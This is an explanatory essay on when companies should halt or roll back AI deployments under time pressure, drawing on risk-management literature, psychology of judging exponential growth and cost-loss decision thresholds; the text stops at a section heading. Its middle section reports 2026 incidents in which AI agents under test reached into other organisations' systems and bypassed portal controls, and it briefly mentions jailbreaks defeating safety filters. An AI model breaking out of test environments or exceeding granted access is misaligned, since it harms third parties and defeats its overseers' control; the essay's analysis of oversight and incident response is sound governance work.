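# Decisions to halt or continue deployment under time pressure

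## The decision, the options and the time available

People who run a technology sometimes have to decide whether to stop it while they still know little about how dangerous it is. The problem is old in engineering and medicine. Managers at a space agency face it when an engineer raises a doubt the night before a launch, and health ministries face it when a few vaccinated patients fall ill with something rare. Companies that build artificial intelligence now face it too, because some faults in their products appear only once the public is using them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) calls the version that governments face the "evidence dilemma". Regulating before the evidence is strong may produce useless or unnecessary rules, but waiting may allow serious harm.

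A halt is any decision to stop training, testing, releasing or offering a technology, temporarily or permanently.

### An update under suspicion

Suppose a company sells access to an AI model, and several hundred online pharmacies use it to answer customers' questions on their websites. On Monday the company releases an update. By Wednesday morning eleven customers have complained that the model told them to take too much of a medicine, and one of them is in hospital. The old version drew two or three such complaints a week. The update may be at fault, or some customers may have misread the answers. Engineers can find out by putting several thousand stored questions to both versions and having pharmacists grade the answers, but this will take until Saturday.

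The company can simply continue, leaving the update in place and looking into the complaints at the normal pace.

It can also continue and watch more closely, by keeping full records of every conversation about doses and asking the pharmacies to report anything odd, but customers stay exposed in the meantime. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) treat monitoring more as a way to detect and escalate problems than as a way to reduce risk directly. They say its value depends on whether a warning sign triggers a human review, a restriction or a rollback in time.

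A restriction is a partial halt, which removes some users, uses or functions and leaves the rest running. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, adapted the methods of computer-security teams to AI and sorted restrictions into four kinds. The pharmacy company could use any of them:

- limits on users, such as admitting only pharmacies where a member of staff checks every answer;
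- limits on frequency, such as a cap on questions per hour, which slows the harm without removing it;
- limits on capabilities or features, such as a filter that blocks any answer containing a dose;
- limits on uses, such as a ban on medical questions altogether.

The filter would probably rely on a safety classifier, a separate program that reads questions or answers and flags the dangerous ones. Such filters work better against accidents than against determined people, who can try a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get a model past its safeguards. One public competition collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies, according to Ziosi and colleagues. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) gives a real example of a restriction, in which Google paused its Gemini model's ability to generate images of people in February 2024.

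A rollback replaces the released version with the earlier one. It suits the pharmacy case fairly well, because complaints rose after the update and the old version has a track record. However, it also undoes whatever the update had improved. It doesn't help if the old version has the same fault, so O'Brien and colleagues allow for pulling earlier versions as well. Some companies include these options in their own safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes NVIDIA's framework, which lists both rolling back a model and ending its availability as possible responses to serious misuse.

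Last, the company can withdraw the model completely. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish taking it off the market, cutting power to the machines that run it, and destroying it, and they add that relaunch could be banned until an independent reviewer approves it. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta took down its science model Galactica after three days, but hardly anyone had come to depend on either. The pharmacies depend on the assistant, so if it disappears on Wednesday afternoon, a customer who asks whether two medicines are safe together gets no answer. O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would become less willing to withdraw models as other products came to rely on them, and recommended that developers and customers agree on fallbacks beforehand, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff.

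The company can combine these options. It could keep the update running for pharmacies where staff check every answer and put everyone else back on the old version until Saturday.

All of this assumes the company still controls access. If it had published the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone could be running a copy. O'Brien and colleagues leave such models out of their framework because developers largely cannot enforce restrictions on them.

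### Halts before public release

The pharmacy company has to decide after a release, but a developer can stop earlier, and developers of frontier models (those at or near the highest level of capability at the time) sometimes do. A training run is the long computation in which a developer repeatedly adjusts a model's weights using examples. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones. An evaluation is a systematic test of a model's abilities, weaknesses or likely effects, before or after release. Internal deployment makes a model available only within the company that built it, while public deployment makes it available to outside users.

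Since the arrival of AI agents, it is no longer safe to assume that a model still in testing can't hurt anyone. An agent is a system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks, using tools such as a web browser, with little human involvement. An assistant that gives the wrong dose can do harm only if a person follows the advice, but an agent connected to a pharmacy's ordering system could place several hundred orders for the wrong quantity before anyone read the first one. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by a committee of Chinese and international experts, cites incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in which models under test reached beyond the test environment and affected real systems.

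### False halts and missed halts

A false halt is a halt made because of a danger that turns out to be absent or minor. If the company rolls back on Wednesday and the pharmacists find on Saturday that both versions make mistakes equally often, the company has needlessly deprived its customers of a better product for three days and damaged its reputation. A missed halt is a decision to continue when the danger was real. Both terms describe how a decision turned out, not whether it was sensible, since someone with weak evidence can choose sensibly and still be wrong.

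With the same evidence, making one error rarer makes the other more common. If staff roll back updates after three complaints instead of ten, they catch bad updates sooner but also remove more good ones. O'Brien and colleagues describe the same difficulty with automatic alerts, where designers have to limit both false alarms and missed dangers. They also warn of "alert fatigue" among the people who respond to the alerts.

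A missed halt is also easier to discover than a false one, since it tends to come to light when people get hurt. After a false halt, the complaints may well stop, but they might have stopped anyway, and the company can go on believing it prevented a disaster. So the comparison planned for Saturday is worth finishing even if the company has already rolled back.

### Time to harm and time to confirmation

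How hard the choice is depends mostly on two durations. Time to harm is how long the damage takes to become large or irreversible if nobody acts. Time to confirmation is how long it takes to get evidence that could settle whether the danger is real. For the pharmacy company, time to confirmation is three days.

Suppose the fault affects only vitamin D, and the overdoses would take months to do harm. The company can leave the update running, wait until Saturday and then act on good evidence. Now suppose the fault affects a blood thinner, and a patient who takes too much could bleed seriously within a day or two. If the company waits until Saturday for proof, some patients will already have been harmed.

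The decision is hard only when harm may occur before the company can confirm the danger, and the company rarely knows for certain that it will. On Wednesday it has eleven complaints about particular medicines and doesn't know which others the fault affects, so it has to guess both how dangerous the fault is and how soon it will cause harm. Even then, the choice can be easy if a halt has almost no downside. The company must also allow for the time a halt takes to work. If a rollback takes six hours to reach every pharmacy, it has to begin at least six hours before the damage becomes serious.

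Closer watching can shorten the time to confirmation because evidence comes in faster. A restriction can lengthen the time to harm because fewer people are exposed, which is much of its appeal when the evidence is poor. A full halt may protect everyone but slow the investigation if it cuts off new cases. The company can avoid most of this delay by saving its records first. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, an undated post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives similar advice for the first hours, when a team may know only that something abnormal happened. It recommends securing the logs, recording which version of the model was running, and pausing access where possible while the team checks whether the behaviour recurs.

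Some harms leave no time for a meeting. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a model that is about to output instructions for making a new pathogen. The damage may be done once the text reaches the user, so they would let a filter block it automatically, much as a nuclear reactor shuts itself down on abnormal readings. Such devices apply a stopping rule, a condition fixed in advance that requires a halt as soon as it holds. O'Brien and colleagues also want people to keep the power to halt manually, since nobody can list every danger beforehand.

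### Where the time pressure comes from

A company may be short of time because the harm is spreading. Each day more customers ask about doses, and in other cases a fault may pass from one system to the next. The spread leaves less time before more harm occurs, which is a reason to stop sooner.

Competition creates a different pressure. If a rival offers a similar assistant, each day without service gives the pharmacies a reason to switch, which makes a halt more expensive even though the danger to patients hasn't changed. O'Brien and colleagues feared that companies which withdrew a model as a precaution would fall behind less careful ones. Bengio and colleagues use the term "race to the bottom" for competition that leads everyone to cut precautions step by step.

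Schedules can also force a decision before the evidence is in. Suppose the company has promised to switch on the assistant for a national pharmacy chain on Thursday, two days before the evidence is due. The date has no bearing on whether the update is dangerous, but the company must decide by then, even in the vitamin D case, where the harm alone would have allowed it to wait. Postponing the launch would also be a halt, and a contract and perhaps a public announcement would make it harder.

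In a tense meeting, people are likely to call all of these pressures "urgency". It helps to ask which one they mean, because pressure from rivals and schedules mostly pushes people to continue.

When harm is spreading, the people deciding may also misjudge its speed. Perceived escalation is their belief about how fast a danger is growing, and it can differ from the measured growth. Suppose the company received one complaint on Monday, three on Tuesday and seven on Wednesday. The danger seems to more than double each day, but the share of answers with a wrong dose, which is the figure that matters, could have been flat since Monday. If a customer's angry post spread online on Tuesday evening, it may have prompted people to report strange answers they would otherwise have ignored. A growing danger can also look stable if pharmacies fail to pass complaints on.

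Public statistics on AI have the same weakness. The World Internet Conference reports that a media monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, counted about 2,700 AI incidents and hazards in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025, and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. It warns that press coverage and changes in collection methods affect these totals, so they don't show how much actual incidents have increased.

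### Who decides, and what each of them can see

On-call staff usually see the trouble first and in the most detail. They have the complaints, the logs and the assistant's answers, but may know little about the consequences of a halt. Executives know the contracts and launch dates, but probably know the logs only through a hurried summary. A board of directors sees mainly what the executives bring to it. A regulator can compare companies, and might be the only party to notice that three companies' assistants have started recommending the same wrong dose. A government can weigh consequences outside the industry, such as the load on hospitals, but depends on others for nearly all the technical facts.

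Regulators and governments also depend on others to tell them about incidents. The World Internet Conference examined 24 countries and found reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses in only six. Ziosi and colleagues note that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal deployment than about how they decide on public releases. They cite researchers who suspect that companies may largely lack internal rules for such decisions.

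Someone inside the company still needs the authority to halt a deployment. O'Brien and colleagues left open how companies should divide that authority, but wanted every developer to specify it in a written plan. One precedent they drew on was Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on the production line stop the line. Amazon gave its customer-support staff a similar power to pull a product after reports of defects. Giving more people this power makes missed halts less likely but unnecessary ones more likely. Three years after O'Brien and colleagues' paper, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still lists standard playbooks for revoking access or rolling back a model as work to be done, along with exercises to clarify who may decide.

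### Sorting dangers by urgency and consequence

A regulator or a large company will face many possible dangers at once. The World Internet Conference proposes prioritizing them by urgency and potential consequences. Urgency is higher when more harm is already occurring, when it is spreading faster, and when there is less time left to intervene. Potential consequences depend on how far the harm could reach, how long it would last, and whether anyone could reverse it. Combining the two dimensions gives four situations, each with its own priority.

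| Urgency | Potential consequences | Priority | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Fairly localised | Rapid response | Share reports between platforms, find similar incidents, act against misuse, warn the people affected |
| Lower, with a long window | Widespread, building up slowly | Long-term monitoring | Track effects on different groups and occupations, adjust training and teaching |
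| High | Widespread and hard to reverse | Safeguards before deployment | Test for dangerous capabilities, restrict or postpone release, keep human takeover and rollback ready |
| Lower | Localised and easy to correct | Routine management | Human review, user feedback, periodic checks |

The pharmacy assistant would probably have counted as routine on Monday. The scheme treats a cluster of similar incidents as a reason to reassess, so the eleven complaints should prompt the company to do so, and a fault involving blood thinners would probably call for rapid response. But the case doesn't fit the scheme neatly, because a fatal bleed is irreversible even if it happens to only a handful of people, and the scheme has no rule for weighing reach against reversibility. It also sets no numerical thresholds and describes the judgements as qualitative, so two careful people could classify the same case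 differently.

The scheme's "window for intervention" is close to time to harm, but the scheme has no equivalent of time to confirmation. It can therefore help a regulator choose which danger to address first, but it can't help the pharmacy company decide whether to act on Wednesday or wait until Saturday.

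## How people judge the speed of a danger, and what haste does to the judgement

By Wednesday the pharmacy company's daily complaints have risen to seven, and somebody in the meeting has to estimate how many will come in on Saturday. Psychologists have studied this kind of estimate since the 1970s. People usually guess far too low when they extend a fast-growing series of numbers, but they can guess too high when they rely on striking reports. Believing that time is short also changes how they weigh the evidence.

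### Fast growth looks slower than it is

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every period, such as a count that doubles each day. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) showed people an index of pollution for five successive years (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and asked them to estimate its value five years after the last figure. Each figure is about 2.7 times the one before, so the index would reach roughly 22,000. Ninety percent of participants guessed less than half the correct figure. In some versions of the task, two-thirds guessed less than a tenth of it, and explaining exponential growth beforehand didn't help.

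A simple model fits these guesses. A series that follows y = e^(bx) multiplies by e^b at each step. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) summarised earlier results as showing that people continue the series as if the factor were αe^(βb), where α is about 1 and β is usually below 0.2. In the pollution series b is 1, so someone with a β of 0.2 multiplies by about 1.2 each year instead of 2.7, and predicts roughly 400 five years after the series reaches 148. Wagenaar and Timmers found that giving people more data points didn't improve their guesses, so the pharmacy company can't expect hourly complaint counts to solve the problem.

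Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that people misjudged exponential growth considerably less when they were given a falling series instead of a rising one. With the falling series, about a quarter of those who worked with numbers gave the correct answer. The pharmacy company could use this by charting how many answers the assistant gives per complaint, which falls as complaints multiply.

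Five numbers don't determine a curve, and real pollution eventually levels off, so a low guess isn't necessarily foolish. Jones (1977), in *Polynomial Perception of Exponential Growth*, also disputed the model and argued that people continue the series as a different kind of curve. The underestimate itself has held up well. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) had 521 people extend trends in scatterplots. They extended straight lines accurately but consistently underestimated exponential growth when the data were noisy, whether they pointed to a spot on the chart or typed a number.

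The bias also appears when people's own safety is at stake. In March 2020, when US coronavirus cases were doubling about every three days, Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked Americans to estimate the number of cases on each of the previous five days (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). Participants overestimated the first three days and underestimated the last two, which made the curve nearly straight. They underestimated the growth by 45.7% on average, and conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did.

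Lammers and colleagues then tried to correct the error. In their second study, they told half the participants that cases kept doubling every three days, and those participants drew a more accurate curve. In their third, they gave all participants the current number of cases and the doubling time, and asked them to predict the total 15 days later, after five doublings, when there would be 32 times as many cases. Half of the participants first wrote down an estimate for each three-day step, and their final figures were 173% higher than those of people who estimated only the final total. Both corrections also raised support for social distancing, but the evidence for this was weaker. If the corrections had no effect, differences that large would still occur by chance about one time in fifty. Most earlier attempts to correct the bias had failed. Lammers and colleagues suspected that a threat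 to people's own families made them more willing to learn.

The stepwise method has no drawback, so the pharmacy company may as well use it. If complaints double every day, the seven received on Wednesday become 14 on Thursday, 28 on Friday and 56 on Saturday.

### Clustered reports look like acceleration

Few people have a series of numbers in front of them when they judge a danger. They mostly go by examples, and they tend to think something is common if examples come to mind easily, a habit known as the availability heuristic. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2009), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, note that fresh examples may lead people to take excessive precautions, and a lack of examples may lead them to ignore a real risk.

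In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) describe how alarm about a danger can spread through a whole society. Somebody voices an alarm, other people repeat it because they have no information of their own, and each repetition makes it easier to recall and so more believable. Some people join in because doubt would make them look callous. One of the paper's cases is Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. After a 1989 television programme linked it to cancer in children, apple sales fell sharply and the manufacturer withdrew it from food crops, although scientists disagreed about the size of the risk. Kuran and Sunstein accept that such campaigns sometimes do good. They propose better insulating civil servants from public pressure and creating a scientific database that anyone could consult.

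Their evidence is much weaker than the evidence on exponential growth. They chose their case histories after the fact, and critics can dispute whether any one of those alarms was excessive. The mechanism is still worth checking for when reports of a danger arrive close together, as reports about AI agents did in the summer of 2026.

### An AI example: when the incidents happened and when the public heard

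That summer, several AI companies admitted that their agents had got into other organisations' computer systems, mostly during tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* (2026) gives the dates when Anthropic, Google and OpenAI made their announcements. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's cases dated back to April. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 covers the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026), published by The Hacker News in September, is about a statistics site of Australia's public health insurance scheme.

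| Incident | Date of event | Date of disclosure | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models enter the systems of three organisations | From April | 30 July | Three to four months for the earliest |
| Google's Gemini enters the systems of three companies | May | 18 September | About four months |
| An OpenAI agent reads non-public files on the Medicare portal | June | September | Two to four months |
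| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | Three to ten days |

The incidents began about a month apart, but two were disclosed within two weeks in July and two more in September. Someone following the news would have heard of no such break-in before 16 July and of four affected organisations by the end of the month. Meta added a similar admission on 5 August. The earliest incident was by then about three months old, but a reader could naturally have concluded that AI agents had suddenly begun to break out in July.

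Over the whole period, though, the disclosures were only modestly more bunched than the incidents. The four incidents occurred over eleven to fifteen weeks, depending on the day in April when the first one happened, and the disclosures came over nine to eleven weeks. The distortion comes mostly from the sudden start of the disclosures and their order, since the last incident became public first.

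One disclosure can also lead to another. KTVU reports that Google came forward after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*, and that Anthropic found its cases by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs. Anthropic announced them nine days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, after which OpenAI paused some of its own work. Attention to one incident probably led companies and journalists to look for others. A cascade works partly in this way, but here the search found real events.

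News reports may also lead people to count one event twice. In October, Hindustan Times reported "previously undisclosed" incidents in which four Anthropic models had reached outside systems during tests, citing the prospectus for the company's stock market flotation. But Anthropic had announced three break-ins in July, and Reuters had reported a fourth in September. The prospectus attributes its four incidents to the same kind of mistake, an internet connection that should have been off, so they may well be the ones already reported.

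None of this proves that the danger was steady. Four incidents are too few to show a trend, and when companies take up to four months to disclose an event, the most recent months will look quieter than they were. When Spain's data protection authority announced its first data breach blamed on an autonomous agent, it said that one notification could not establish a statistical trend, according to Help Net Security's *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent* (2026). The best figure would be the number of break-ins per evaluation run, measured the same way every month. Anthropic's review gives a starting figure of three organisations in 141,000 runs, but a single rate cannot show growth.

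The public had also made the opposite mistake of underestimating the danger. In June, anyone relying on the news would have thought it was hypothetical, although at least two companies' models had already entered other people's systems.

### How fast AI capabilities are growing

There are better measurements of what the models can do. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, expresses their ability as a time horizon. It times skilled people on a large set of mostly software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take those people two hours, however long the model itself takes. METR's first paper on the method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

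The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) does something similar for computer security tasks, but requires success 80% of the time. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025 and revised it to 4.7 months in February 2026. The table converts these figures, and two later ones based on METR's data, into growth per year. The figure for models since 2023 comes from Poleg, in *Data Dashboard*, and the one for models since 2024 comes from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026).

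| Measure | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| METR, 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months | 3.3 times |
| METR, models since 2023 | About 129 days | 7 times |
| METR, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| AISI, estimate of November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, estimate of February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |

Changing only the starting year changes the estimated growth in METR's measure from 7 times a year to 17 times. AISI's reading of METR's data, at an 80% success rate and starting from late 2024, gives a doubling time of 4.2 months. AISI found its own February estimate fairly stable, since leaving out any one model kept it between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Two models released afterwards, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than that trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a faster trend.

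Measurements of individual models are much less certain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks and few remained to show the limit of its ability. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more. The estimate also depends heavily on the required success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Opus 4.5's horizon falls from 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success to 27 minutes at 80%.

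METR's May chart caused a good deal of alarm on social media. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, thought the alarm unjustified because succeeding half the time at programming tasks is a low bar. Naam made a stronger objection in November, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). Using data from OpenAI on its own staff's work, he argued that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time had grown far more slowly between June and October than METR's chart would imply. Real work is messier than a test with a clear right answer, and METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work.

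Two other results from late 2026 suggest faster growth. METR staff spent August to October inside Anthropic, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models at about twice its earlier rate. The ratio is 1.9 on Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of doing the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowered the ratio to 1.4. METR warned that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to take much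 of the conclusion on trust.

The other result is from December. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Both models took control of it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The conditions favoured the attacker. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network had no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

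Specialists had underestimated both. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its network, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems), says METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. These two surprises suggest that expertise does not remove the bias Wagenaar and Sagaria found, but they are weak evidence that experts share it, since people remember the forecasts that failed.

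The dates of the incidents show no clear acceleration, while the capability tests show rapid growth, though nobody knows the exact rate. These findings are compatible because whether an agent gets into someone else's system depends both on its skill and on whether somebody left the internet connection on. A company will probably overreact if it treats the July headlines as a measure of growth, but it may miss the growth shown in the tests if it dismisses the headlines as a media effect.

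### Haste lowers the bar for evidence

People who decide quickly make more mistakes. Psychologists call this the speed–accuracy trade-off and usually explain it with the drift-diffusion model, which Ratcliff (1978) introduced in *A Theory of Memory Retrieval*.

Suppose a pharmacist grades the assistant's answers one at a time and keeps a running score. The score goes up when an answer is worse under the update and down when it is better. Single answers vary a lot, so the score fluctuates, but if the update is faulty, the score will rise on average. She halts deployment if the score reaches an upper boundary and continues it if the score reaches a lower one. If someone tells her to hurry, she moves both boundaries closer to the starting score and so decides on less evidence.

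Let a be the distance from the start to each boundary, v the average drift and s the amount of noise. The chance of reaching the wrong boundary is

1 / (1 + e^(2av/s²))

and the average time to a decision is (a/v) × tanh(av/s²), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. With v and s both set to 1, a pharmacist whose boundary is 1.5 makes the wrong decision about 5% of the time. If she halves the boundary to 0.75, she decides almost three times as fast and is wrong about 18% of the time. Whether that is a good bargain depends on what delay costs, which is the subject of optimal stopping theory.

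In this example, haste adds equally to false halts and missed halts. But suppose the pharmacist starts with the score half a unit below zero, because most past alarms turned out to be nothing. She will then miss a real fault about 13% of the time with the wide boundaries and about 59% with the narrow ones, while her false halts rise only from 1.6% to 3.4%. The head start is a third of the way to the distant boundary but two-thirds of the way to the near one, so it affects her decision much more when she is in a hurry. It corresponds here to a belief, before any grading, that the update is 73% likely to be fine, which may be a sensible belief rather than a prejudice. If she had started out equally suspicious of the update, haste would have mainly increased her false halts instead.

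The model accounts very well for quick choices in experiments, such as judging which way a cloud of dots is moving. There is some dispute over what haste changes. *The Hare and the Tortoise* (Rae, Heathcote and colleagues, 2014) found that people told to hurry also extract poorer evidence from what they see, so lower boundaries may not fully explain the effect of haste. Most of these decisions take a second or two, whereas a company's decision over three days involves meetings and several people, so the model is only a useful analogy for an organisation.

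### What hurried people look at

Hurried people also change which evidence they use. Wright (1974), in *The Harassed Decision Maker*, had students judge cars from descriptions that listed several features. Under time pressure, the students relied on fewer features and gave more weight to unfavourable ones. Ben Zur and Breznitz (1981), in *The Effect of Time Pressure on Risky Choice Behavior*, found that people who had little time to choose between gambles looked longer at the possible losses and chose the safer bets. Later results are more mixed. Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann (2013), in *Tempus Fugit*, found that time pressure made people more cautious about pure losses but had no effect when they could only gain.

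Wright's result suggests that hurried managers may either halt too readily or keep going, depending on the question in front of them. When they are deciding whether to launch, the unfavourable evidence is the list of faults, and dwelling on it favours a halt. But if somebody has proposed a halt, managers who dwell on the angry customers and broken contract it would cause will keep going.

Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1988), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, studied how people change the way they make decisions when they have less time. Participants chose between gambles whose details were hidden in boxes on a computer screen. They opened each box with a mouse, so the experimenters could see what they looked at and in what order. With 25 seconds, people mostly worked faster and became somewhat more selective about what they opened. With 15 seconds, they also switched to comparing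 all the gambles on one important feature before moving to another. In simulations, this method worked better than starting a complete assessment and running out of time. Rieskamp and Hoffrage (2008), in *Inferences Under Time Pressure*, also found that people used simpler strategies when time was short.

This helps if the pharmacy company first compares its options by how many patients each could harm, but if its executives usually look first at the launch date, a simpler method will lead them to the wrong answer sooner.

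Organisations may narrow in a similar way. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, argued that an organisation under threat uses less information, concentrates control at the top and relies on its best-practised responses. They thought this would help with a familiar threat but do harm when the situation had really changed. They based the theory on existing research, without new experiments, and later tests have had mixed results. When Gladstein and Reilly (1985), in *Group Decision Making under Threat*, put business students in charge of simulated companies, threat reduced the groups' use of information but did not concentrate control. Driskell and Salas (1991), in *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, found that people under stress paid more attention to what their partners thought, which conflicts with the theory's claim that leaders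 stop listening. The evidence therefore supports the claim about information better than the claim about control.

### Action, omission and the default

Haste can favour intervention, though not always, because people who hear an alarm may feel that somebody must do something. *Action Bias Among Elite Soccer Goalkeepers* (Bar-Eli, Azar, Ritov and colleagues, 2007) provides the best-known evidence of this bias, from 286 penalty kicks. Goalkeepers dived to one side 94% of the time. They saved a third of the shots when they stayed in the centre, but only 13 or 14% when they dived. A survey suggested that goalkeepers dived because they felt worse about letting in a goal if they had stood still.

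The figure of a third is based on only 18 kicks for which the goalkeeper stood still, and kickers would surely aim for the corners more often if goalkeepers regularly did so. Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals Play Minimax*, studied a much larger set of penalties and concluded that kickers and goalkeepers choose roughly as game theory recommends. It is also doubtful that diving counts as an intervention, since goalkeepers normally dive and would have to explain afterwards why they had stood still.

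Other experiments found a preference for doing nothing. In *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron (1990) described a flu that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children and a vaccine that would prevent it but kill some children itself. They asked how many vaccine deaths people would accept. Anyone who only wanted a child to survive should have accepted any number below 10, but many people wanted a much lower one, and some refused the vaccine if it carried any risk. This preference for harm through inaction over equal or smaller harm through action is called omission bias.

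Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decisions*, attributed omission bias to the wording of the questions and found little sign of it when they asked in other ways. Baron and Ritov (2004) responded in *Omission Bias, Individual Differences, and Normality* with new experiments in which the bias reappeared, although some participants favoured action instead. Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022) pooled the published experiments and found that people judge harmful acts more severely than harmful omissions on average, with large differences between studies. The bias is probably real, but it varies too much for anyone to predict from it what a given group of managers will do.

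What counts as normal seems to explain much of the disagreement. Zeelenberg and colleagues (2002), in *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret*, asked people about football coaches whose teams had just lost. People expected a coach who kept the same players and lost again to feel more regret than one who made changes and lost again. Without the earlier defeat, they expected the coach who made changes to regret the loss more.

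None of these studies of action and omission varied how much time people had. In the closest direct test, *Oops, I Did It Again* (Betsch, Haberstroh, Molter and Glöckner, 2004), people learned a routine and then worked under time pressure on a changed task in which the routine was no longer worthwhile. They often went back to the routine, even when they had meant to drop it. This fits the pharmacist's head start and what Staw and colleagues expected of organisations. The claim that haste strengthens whatever an organisation does by default therefore has better support than the claim that haste favours intervention, although nobody has tested either claim on real companies deciding under time pressure whether to halt.

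The claim about defaults is also too easy to confirm, since one can look at what a company did and call that its default. To test the claim, one has to identify the default before looking at what the company did, by asking what will happen if the meeting ends without a decision. At the pharmacy company, the update will keep running, so haste should lead to missed halts. If a rule took every update offline after ten complaints until an executive restored it, haste should lead to false halts.

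Outside events can also change the default. Before July 2026, every AI company kept its agents running. By September, several companies had admitted to break-ins, and a rival that still kept its agents running had to explain why, like the coach with the losing team.

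## Acting now or waiting for confirmation

To do better than its default, the company has to compare the cost of a halt with the harm it might prevent.

### A threshold for a single decision

Suppose a halt costs C whether or not the danger is real, and prevents a loss of L if it is. If the danger is real with probability p, continuing costs pL on average, so halting is cheaper when p exceeds C/L. If a rollback costs the pharmacy company $20,000 and a faulty update would do $400,000 of harm, the threshold is 5%. At a probability of 10%, the company should roll back even though the update is probably fine. Nine in ten such rollbacks would be false halts, but on average the policy would prevent twice as much harm as it cost.

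Weather forecasters have long used the rule that it is worth acting when the probability of a harmful event exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would prevent. *GenCast* (2023), which describes an AI weather model, credits the rule to a 1952 paper by Thompson. *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment* (2026) uses it to value the forecasts that help an electricity company decide how many repair crews to request before a storm. In *A Weather Foundation Model for the Power Grid* (2025), sending a crew to remove ice costs $50,000 and the avoidable loss is $400,000. If the crew could prevent all of that loss, it should go when the probability of icing exceeds 12.5%. If it could prevent only half, the threshold would be 25%.

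Partial measures can be the best choice for AI too. Suppose a filter on doses costs the pharmacy company $2,000 and prevents half the harm, or $200,000. The filter is worthwhile once the probability of a fault exceeds 1%. Rolling back instead costs another $18,000 and prevents the other $200,000 of harm, so it is the better choice only above 9%. Between 1% and 9%, the company should use the filter and leave the update running.

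The rule can also be used to calculate how much evidence is worth. In the icing example, decisions based on the forecast cost $17,151 less on average than decisions based on how often icing usually occurs. A perfect forecast would have saved about $30,000, so no investigation could be worth more than that. Evidence that couldn't move the probability across the threshold would be worth nothing, because the decision would stay the same.

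The threshold can change if a halt depends on other people's cooperation. Roulston and Smith's *The boy who cried wolf* adds a compliance rate, the share of warnings that people obey. If this rate is fixed, the best threshold is still C/L. But if people stop obeying after false alarms, the formula gives a higher threshold, because each false alarm makes later warnings less effective. This matters little for the pharmacy company, which can roll back the update itself, but it would matter if the company had to ask several hundred pharmacies to switch the assistant off.

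### How delay changes the answer

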